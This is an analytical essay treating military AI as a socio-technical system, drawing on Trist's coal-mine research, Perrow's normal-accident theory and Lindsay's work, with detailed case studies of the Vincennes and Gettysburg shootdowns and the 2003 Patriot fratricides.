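# AI in national security as a socio-technical system: how model complexity, interpretability and automation trade off

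## What a socio-technical system is, and how its layers affect one another

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in satellite images, sort reports, propose targets and, in some air defences, launch missiles. In each case the software is one part of a larger arrangement. Sensors supply its data, people read its output, and their organisation has its own habits and rules about who may act on what. Researchers call such an arrangement a socio-technical system because its results depend jointly on the technology and on the people, organisations and rules around it. The idea comes from British coal mines around 1950, where better machines had not produced the output managers expected.

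### The coal mines

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for social research, began studying the newly nationalised coal industry. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published their explanation of these problems in 1951.

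Under the older "hand-got" method, small groups led themselves and carried out the whole cycle of work at the coal face. Mechanisation brought the "longwall" method, which needed far more men at once. In *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology*, Lund, Johansson and Lööw (2024) describe how teams of 40 to 50 men over three shifts replaced the small groups, with each man doing one narrow task and none having a view of the whole operation. The men also worked further apart and found it harder to keep in touch. Managers then had to add a level of supervision to coordinate work that the groups had once coordinated themselves. Trist and Bamforth called what the miners had lost "responsible autonomy". *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) explains that their evidence was qualitative and came from long interviews with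 twenty miners, as well as interviews with managers and trainers.

That left open whether the machinery itself required the new organisation, as most engineers of the time assumed. Bamforth had already found a counterexample in the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, where miners using newer equipment had gone back to self-managing groups, with low absenteeism and high output. The regional coal board stopped the research there and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. A later study in Durham showed that such groups could work a longwall face, which the board's officials had said was impossible. The Tavistock researchers compared two longwall faces with similar equipment, conditions and men, one organised conventionally and the other run by groups of 40 to 50 who divided jobs and shifts among themselves. Trist reports that the self-managing face produced 25% more output at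 lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absenteeism.

The 25% figure comes from one matched comparison, reported by researchers who had hoped for the result, so its exact size should not carry much weight. The comparison does show that the same machines can give different results under different organisation, which is the claim that matters for military systems. The National Coal Board did not dispute the findings, but it had other priorities and did not pursue them.

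The term now used for this work, "joint optimisation", came later. Trist and Bamforth had looked for the best match between the technical and social parts. Trist credits the stronger idea of joint optimisation to his colleague Fred Emery, who developed it during a Norwegian project on industrial democracy in the 1960s. Machines obey natural laws and people have their own purposes, but neither produces anything without the other, so an improvement designed for one alone tends to leave the whole worse than it could be. If output is a function f(t, s) of the technical design t and the organisation of work s, engineers who choose t first and let s follow can be sure of reaching the highest f only if the best t is the same for every s, but in the mines the best t depended on s.

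### Five layers and one radar alert

A military AI system has five layers: the algorithm, the sensors and data, the human operators, the organisation, and policy. In an invented example, the radar at a coastal air-defence post picks up an object and measures its speed, height and heading. A model compares these measurements with past recordings and gives the object a threat score between 0 and 1, and any score above 0.8 sets off an alert. The operator then calls the aircraft by radio, looks it up in the civil flight schedule and reports to the commander. The commander may fire only under a rule of engagement, a standing order that sets out when force is permitted. Here the rule requires that a person has confirmed the object as hostile.

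Headquarters, worried about small drones, now lowers the threshold to 0.6. Alerts rise from 20 to 200 in an eight-hour shift and, because real attacks are rare, nearly all of the extra ones are false. The operator's time for each alert falls from 24 minutes to less than two and a half. If the radio call and the schedule take five minutes, the operator cannot finish them and starts to confirm objects based on the score. The commander still receives the same form with the same box ticked, and on paper everyone is obeying the rule of engagement, but the new threshold in the algorithm layer has stopped the human check two layers away from working.

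Effects also run in the other direction. Suppose the ministry's lawyers amend the rule to require operators to record why each object counted as hostile. A score alone doesn't include a reason, so the developers must add some form of explanation or replace the model with a simpler one that an operator can follow.

How far such effects spread depends on coupling, the degree to which a change or fault in one layer quickly affects another. Coupling depends in large part on how much time people have to respond. An operator watching for smugglers' planes can set a doubtful alert aside for an hour and ask a colleague. When a missile is forty seconds away, the operator has no time to do this, and an error in the score reaches the commander almost unchanged.

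The organisation layer includes people whom accident reports easily overlook. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) distinguish the developers who build an AI system and the users who rely on it from the "integrators" who fit it into an existing staff and its procedures. They argue that when something goes wrong, people blame the design or the user and overlook integration. Their example is a cipher, which can fail in use even when its mathematics is very strong. In 1942 Japanese forces kept using one codeword, AF, for a planned target. American codebreakers suspected that AF was Midway, broadcast a false message that the island was short of water, and soon read a Japanese report that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues attribute the Japanese defeat that followed partly to poor training in using the code. One example chosen to fit the argument cannot show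 how often failures start with integration, but it does show that a component can pass all its own tests and still fail in use.

### Terms, and two suspected trade-offs

Model complexity is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) and interactions a model uses to reach its output. A rule with three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible cases, which an operator could check on one sheet of paper. A rule with thirty such inputs has more than a billion cases, and a modern neural network also has millions or billions of parameters. Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a model gave an output and predict what would change it. It is related to complexity, but a rule with thirty inputs is still easy to understand if it amounts to "raise an alert when any of these is true".

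Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. If the coastal post's model learned from summer recordings, the first autumn migration of geese causes a distribution shift. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance under such conditions. A brittle model might mark hundreds of geese as drones, while a less brittle one would become only slightly less accurate. Jatho and Kroll (2022) describe a typical case from the image models of that time in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US naval journal. Training a model on one kind of distortion, such as electrical noise, could make it perform as well as people on that distortion without improving its performance on any other. They add that a model gives an output even when nothing it has learned applies, so the operator may get no sign that conditions have changed.

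Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. For example, an operator who sees no alert may stop looking at the radar picture. A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's output before it takes effect. Many policies rely on this approval as the main safeguard, but automation bias can lead the person to approve outputs without checking them. Jatho and Kroll ask whether a gunner under fire would question a targeting system that is right 98% of the time in tests, when a trained soldier is right 88% of the time (both figures are hypothetical). A higher average gives the gunner less reason to check, even though it provides little information about the particular case the gunner faces.

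These terms let us state two suspected trade-offs precisely enough to test. One is that using a more complex model to gain accuracy reduces interpretability. A simple model that matched the complex one on the real task would count against this, as would an explanation method that let operators foresee the complex model's mistakes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded researchers to look for such a method.

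The other suspicion is that automation makes a system less robust, so that the more work a machine does, the better the system performs in expected conditions and the more abruptly it fails outside them. One plausible mechanism is loss of skill. Jatho and Kroll note that people get worse at a task when they no longer do it by hand, yet they must still catch the machine's errors. An automated system that returned control early enough for a practised crew to use it would count against the hypothesis, as would evidence that crews working by hand fail just as abruptly under the same pressure.

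A remedy in one layer can cause trouble in others. Extra sensors, for example, are meant to make a system more robust, since fooling radar and camera together is harder than fooling one of them. But each added input also gives the enemy something more to manipulate, and Jatho and Kroll regard the net effect as an open question. They also expect automation bias to grow, because an operator who knows that the machine has combined more sources than any person could read has less reason to overrule it.

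### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in which four distinct failures combined, according to one *Book Review* of his work. He concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

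Perrow's argument rests on two properties of a system. *Beyond Normal Accidents* describes the first, interactive complexity, as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components. The second, tight coupling, means "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a definition the essay *when accidents are normal* takes from his book. Small failures happen in every large system. When interactions are complex, some of these failures will combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot at first understand. When coupling is also tight, the combined failures spread before operators have worked out what is happening. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident because it follows from the way the system is built.

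Two consequences are relevant to military AI. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that added warnings and safeguards can make matters worse, since each is one more part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The *Book Review* also describes a dilemma about authority, in which an organisation designed to meet one need will meet the other badly. Operators must be able to act at once on their own judgement because some interactions can't be foreseen, but tight coupling also makes central control necessary, because what one operator does changes the situation of the others.

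Perrow's thesis "encouraged counterpoint", the psychologist Karl Weick wrote in a passage reprinted in *Organizing for Reliability*. It came from researchers on high-reliability organisations, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations that have few serious accidents despite their complex, tightly coupled technology. They credited constant training, people who check one another's work, and a habit of passing authority in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. That habit directly addresses the dilemma about authority, because the organisation runs centrally on ordinary days and delegates decisions when it has to.

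The dispute is hard to settle with accident records. A carrier that has gone twenty years without a major accident may be well run, or its normal accident may not have happened yet, and Perrow's theory doesn't predict when it should. *Beyond Normal Accidents* finds limits in both theories and proposes a third approach based on systems engineering. The dispute still matters to a military buyer because it affects how to make a system safer. If Perrow is right, the remedy is to loosen the coupling, for instance by building in delays, or not to build the system. His critics' view implies that spending on crews and training can make the same equipment acceptably safe. Different results from two crews with identical equipment would support the critics.

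### Lindsay on orderly problems

Neither theory deals much with an opponent who wants the accident to happen. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) begins with this problem in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He uses a model from economics that divides any decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as the name of an object in a photograph. Judgement means deciding what one wants and what each outcome is worth. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. In commerce, both come from institutions such as technical standards, contracts, courts, and firms that know what they are trying to maximise.

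War tends to destroy these conditions. Lindsay considers eight circumstances that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list as favourable to machine learning, including well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of examples, clear feedback, no need to explain the decision, and a pattern that does not change quickly. War does not meet most of them, because battles are rare and unlike one another, commanders have to justify their orders, and the enemy changes behaviour on purpose. Lindsay therefore expects military AI to succeed to the extent that institutions have already made a problem orderly. He finds the best prospects in logistics, personnel, medicine and more routine intelligence analysis, as well as some combat tasks that doctrine and training have broken into standard steps.

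Lindsay also argues that armed forces that automate more will depend more on skilled staff. Real military software is "a tangled mess of many loops, and loops within loops", rather than the single loop implied by the phrase "human in the loop", and someone must keep adjusting it, repairing it and negotiating for data. As a precedent, Lindsay cites David Parnas, the computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas had pointed out that military software became reliable through repairs in the field, and that programmers in Vietnam had left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks. There would be no time for such repairs in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

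Part of Lindsay's argument is out of date. Lindsay listed long chains of reasoning and common sense among the things machine learning could not handle, and the models of 2026 do a great deal of such work. But better reasoning does not produce records of a war that has not happened, or settle a disagreement between allies over what the war is for. A more serious weakness is that people can call a problem "orderly" just because automation has managed to handle it. The argument is convincing only if they can judge how orderly a problem is before the system goes into service.

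### Kinds of military AI

"Military AI" covers very different tasks, and some involve more orderly problems than others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean when they debate.

Large language models, which generate text, can draft briefings and summarise reports. Their characteristic fault is writing false statements so fluently that a reader cannot detect them from the prose. Decision-support systems gather information, rank options or recommend actions, while a person formally decides. They have existed since the 1970s, at first as hand-written decision trees. The main worry with them is automation bias, because a ranked list of options influences the person's choice. Image recognition finds vehicles, buildings or faces in pictures and video,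 and its main weaknesses are distribution shift and deliberate disguise. One product can combine several kinds of system. MetaConstellation, made by the software company Palantir, combines image recognition, text analysis and user-defined alerts, and takes questions in plain English. In a product like this, if image recognition mislabels a truck, a briefing produced two steps later can confidently repeat the error.

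Automated weapons select or engage targets with little or no human action. Some need to do this only in the last stretch of flight, after jamming has cut the link to the operator, while others work alone throughout an engagement. Their coupling is the tightest of all, because a software error can cause an explosion within seconds. Armed forces have faced this risk longest in air defence.

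## The Aegis warships: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Aegis is the combat system that defends many US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles. It connects a long-range radar, computers, displays and guided missiles, and the crew can set how many decisions it leaves to people, from nearly all to almost none. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American fighters returning to their carrier and destroyed one.

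### From radar echo to missile

When the ship's SPY-1 radar finds an object, the computers open a numbered "track", a running record of its position, course, speed and altitude. A data link sends the track to other ships and aircraft. To identify an aircraft, the ship transmits a radio query and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). In 1988 both airliners and military aircraft used Mode III codes, but only military aircraft used Mode II. Operators also consider the aircraft's route, the airline schedule, its radar emissions and any answer to a radio call.

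If a track looks hostile, an operator assigns it a missile and an illuminator, a radar that lights up the target so the missile can home in on the reflection. On the Vincennes, only the captain or the tactical action officer could release weapons, which required turning a key.

The crew decides how many of these steps to automate by switching on sets of rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, set out the main options:

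| Setting | What the computers do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Track objects and display the data | Label each track as friend, unknown or hostile |
| IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Query aircraft in a chosen area, label tracks by rule, remove false ones such as weather | Check the labels and decide whether to engage |
| Auto SM | Pick out threatening targets and alert the crew | Order the engagement |
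| Auto-Special | Fire at targets that meet preset conditions | Supervise, and halt an engagement if necessary |

These rules are easy to read. For example, one on the Vincennes labelled certain very high tracks as assumed enemies if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. So neither accident involved a model too complex for its users to interpret. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy also trains Aegis crews to prefer their own judgement to the machine's output, more than the Army does with its similar Patriot system.

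### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation of the 1988 shootdown, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded every track second by second and many of the operators' button presses.

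The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force, for Dubai at 06:47 Greenwich time, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed continuously and sent only a Mode III code, 6760. It flew within its 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three miles off the centre line. When the first missile left the ship at 06:54:22, Flight 655 was ten miles away at 12,950 feet, flying at 385 knots and still climbing.

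The captain, Will Rogers, believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship. He was wrong about both the aircraft's identity and its altitude, and the two mistakes had different causes.

The misidentification began with a control box that the identification supervisor used to query aircraft by hand, and which was only partly connected to the rest of the system. Aegis also queried aircraft automatically and attached each reply to a track, and the only code it recorded for Flight 655 was 6760. The supervisor selected the airliner on his box as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the box accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas. During the first few minutes of the flight, the box briefly showed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.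 The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric layers were carrying signals unusually far that day.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14. Another operator put that label on the large screen, and an officer reported an inbound F-14 to headquarters. The crew had reason to believe this because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Standing orders also required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label from the start. But one officer told Captain Rogers that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

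The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates on the crew's voice circuit, began to report that it was descending. Three other crew members later supported him. His console would have shown the altitude rising, but only as a number that he had to compare with the one he remembered. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show live altitude.

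Fogarty thought that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or that he had read out only the range and his listeners took it for altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously change what they perceive to fit that expectation. These explanations are compatible, and neither can be tested now. Memory certainly distorted some of the evidence. One supervisor remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, an altitude it reached only 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell.

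Another explanation involves a change of track number. The Vincennes first shared the airliner over the data link as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and that became its number. About three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474. Anyone who called up the old number would then have read the wrong aircraft's altitude and speed.

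Fogarty ruled out a "crossover" because the link had never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once, but someone could still have asked for 4474 by mistake. The tapes show one operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, when its altitude was 11,900 feet and its speed 448 knots. A crew member recalled Flight 655 at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, though Aegis had it at 8,400. The ship's report that day gave Flight 655's speed as 445 knots, about 60 too high. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and a mistaken request would not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent. Investigators could not check what the captain and his two main advisers had called up on their consoles, because they had no way to extract the data.

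Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and to aim the other, the ship had to turn so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the consoles. The crew sent repeated radio warnings, but these described the aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot might not have known they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency. The crew took his silence as further evidence of an attack.

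Rogers had also rearranged his team for the Gulf. He moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where he had to talk to headquarters by radio as well as assess the threat. A less experienced man took over as air-warfare coordinator. The voice circuit was so crowded that people struggled to speak on it. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the trusted officer could have seen the altitude rising by looking at the console in front of him. Instead, the officer accepted what his subordinates were shouting. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, since the aircraft would still have been an unidentified object flying straight at a ship in battle.

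On the Sides, 18 miles away, several people read the same flight differently from the crew of the Vincennes. One recognised it as a regular airliner, and another judged that it was no threat. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, but it shows that the signals available that morning could support the right answer.

### The machine that worked as designed

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its computers. Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* said that the report's findings faulted the sailors.

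That verdict depends on whether the display counts as part of the machine. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but a sailor on a turning ship had to work out from successive numbers whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Crowe accepted that the sensors had worked, yet in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report he asked for a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and for more work on separating crucial data from the rest. If the display needed that change, its design was partly responsible for the errors.

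Kahn and colleagues credit Aegis with too much when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft. Its computers held a climbing flight path and a code that any aircraft could send. Both were typical of an airliner, but the label on the track was first "assumed enemy" and then F-14. A captain who trusted the whole display would have accepted the wrong label along with the correct measurements.

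The wrong account also spread beyond the ship. The Los Angeles Times, in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, compared Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its normal corridor, an account that was corrected only after the tapes were examined.

### Two fighters over the Red Sea

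On 21 December 2024 the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman attacked Houthi positions in Yemen for the first time. The Houthis replied sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence. Marine Corps Times, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship launched one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land, at 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time (early on 22 December in the Red Sea). The first crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

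A returning fighter could show that it was American in several ways, but most of them were working poorly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest public account of these faults and quotes the investigation at length. Sometimes the IFF display showed old information, and sometimes it did not show Mode 5, the current encrypted military code. At other times the ship failed to match IFF replies to the right tracks.

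Link 16, the radio network on which aircraft report their own position and identity, had been dropping out for weeks. On the night of the shootdown it was down for about three hours, but it came back more than two hours before the ship fired. Task & Purpose reports that the part of the system that handles those self-reports also had defects. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

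It is less certain whether the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) was working. CEC combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one shared track, which can be more accurate than a track from any one of them. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary written before the Navy released its findings, says that CEC was not working that night and that the fault went unreported. Crew members told investigators of IFF "not correlating with CEC", which suggests that CEC was running at least some of the time during the deployment. The commentary also says that a working CEC would have ruled out the accident, which is too strong. Better radar data would have located the jets more precisely, but the crew's problem was identifying whose jets they were.

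A new watch had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so anything still flying towards the carrier looked like another Houthi missile. Investigators attributed the error partly to the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also found the crew too reliant on the ship's technology.

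Others in the strike group had evidence that the targets were friendly. A military lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the ship had reported a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had launched its missiles about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second shot.

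### The Navy's explanation

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not list equipment among the causes.

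Considerable evidence supports this explanation. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen. The plan for protecting the carrier's aircraft was sent out without full approval from the air-defence commander and did not reach every unit. The captain was surprised to learn that jets sent to bomb Yemen were now hunting drones, and he telephoned his superiors to object. A crew that knew the air wing's habits and its plan for the night might have recognised the jets without any electronic reply.

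There is another reason to take the Navy's view seriously. A Navy official told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships "across the board". If so, the fault cannot by itself explain why this cruiser fired. Two crews getting different results with the same equipment would support the high-reliability researchers over Perrow, and this case comes close to that test. The comparison is imperfect because Gettysburg also had trouble with Link 16, and the public record doesn't show how many other crews had to pick out returning jets during a missile attack with IFF failing.

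The Navy's spending suggests that it considers the technical faults serious. By December 2025 it had put more than $55 million into correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. The investigators also listed the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the reasons the captain should not have fired, since he could have understood those problems and allowed for them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from the combination of poor equipment and limited proficiency. His account fits the evidence better than the press release does, because the training mattered most when the equipment was unreliable.

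### Knowing the condition of the system

The Vincennes crew misread data that were mostly correct, whereas the Gettysburg crew trusted a system that was partly broken. But the Vincennes crew also had one piece of bad data, the Mode II code, and nothing on the control box warned them that it might belong to another aircraft. Some of the data on Gettysburg were still good, and investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly.

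Both crews also drew conclusions from silence, which is stronger or weaker evidence depending on the condition of the equipment. As an invented example, suppose that ten friendly jets approach the carrier for every cruise missile, and that a missile never sends a friendly reply. If IFF misses only 1% of friendly jets' replies, a track without a reply has about a 91% chance of being a missile. If IFF misses half of them, the chance falls to about 17%. The operator sees the same blank space in both cases, and has to know how well IFF is working at that moment to interpret it.

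Joining more sensors together probably made this harder to know in one respect. A modern track draws on the ship's own radar, IFF, Link 16 and CEC, so it can remain on the screen when one of them drops out. An operator may then see an "unknown" aircraft where an older, separate instrument would have shown an obvious fault. Some faults also exist only because the parts are connected. A failure to match IFF with CEC can occur while each works properly alone, so testing them one at a time would not reveal it. Perrow called this interactive complexity, and here it affected what the crew knew about the system as well as how the system behaved.

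The Vincennes, by contrast, is evidence for more integration, which would have helped its crew provided that it worked. The automatic system, which tied each IFF reply to a track, held the right code throughout. The false code came from the device that left a person to match replies to tracks. Also, no comparable ship with fewer connections faced the same situation as the Gettysburg that night in the Red Sea, so nobody can say how a simpler system would have done.

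The ignorance on Gettysburg was partly organisational too. Several members of the crew knew that IFF failed often, but the people on watch at the decisive moment did not. A better handover would have helped, though perhaps not for long. The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to one account of the investigation cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). At that rate, a status report is likely to be out of date in little more than two hours, well before a long watch ends. Operators would need the track itself to show which sources were contributing to it and how old the last IFF reply was.

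## The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and it works on land much as Aegis does at sea. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. They also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Any explanation of the two losses must also account for these successes.

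### What the automatic mode left to the crew

Patriot's computers label each track by comparing its flight profile, and other signs such as whether it answers an IFF query, with programmed criteria for each kind of target. The two kinds relevant to the 2003 shootdowns are tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range weapons that fall steeply onto their targets, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. In 2003, two people in a van controlled each battery's engagements, and a battalion headquarters coordinated several batteries.

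In semi-automatic mode, the computers rank the threats, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at any target that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and argued early on that the automatic mode did not suit it. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that they had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because they were planning for nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks are common, and its automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping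 it.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to work through each step by hand, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war confident in the system, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it as engineers added functions to meet new threats, though training and procedures did not change to match.

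### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

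The Patriot system wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the classification criteria were very broad. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A specialist could read these rules, and the investigators could say exactly what was wrong with them. The rules still failed badly when many friendly jets were flying, so a model can be brittle even if it is readable. Readability helped the investigators more than the crew, who saw a symbol but not the criteria behind it. Before the war, someone could have compared the criteria with the flight paths returning coalition aircraft would use, and might have found that they overlapped. This check is much easier with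 written rules than with a neural network, but it only helps if an organisation carries it out.

IFF should have caught the error. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, and the inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment successfully before the engines started, yet investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war generally, as it had in many exercises, and said it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it.

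All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The lack of equipment may have weakened two safeguards that seemed separate. The inquiry believed it might have made the codes harder to obtain. It also left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

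The Ministry of Defence says that training also taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It focused on recognising generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computers would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry puts it at about a minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds, though in a passage mainly about ballistic missiles. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. A minute is long enough to ask another unit about a track if the crew has a good radio link and is in the habit of asking.

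At the policy level, the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the crew followed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and traced the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules. The British account is more convincing because aircraft equipment will sometimes fail, and any such failure could lead to a shootdown if the rules treat a fast, descending object that sends no identification signal as a missile.

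### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had the launchers put on standby, so the system could choose a target but not fire. A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement, and the two main accounts of how it happened conflict.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the incident. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, when a Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. These reports made everyone more confident that it was a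 missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

In Hawley's version, radar interference had created a false missile track, so there was no real missile to confuse with the jet. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from the battalion, told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

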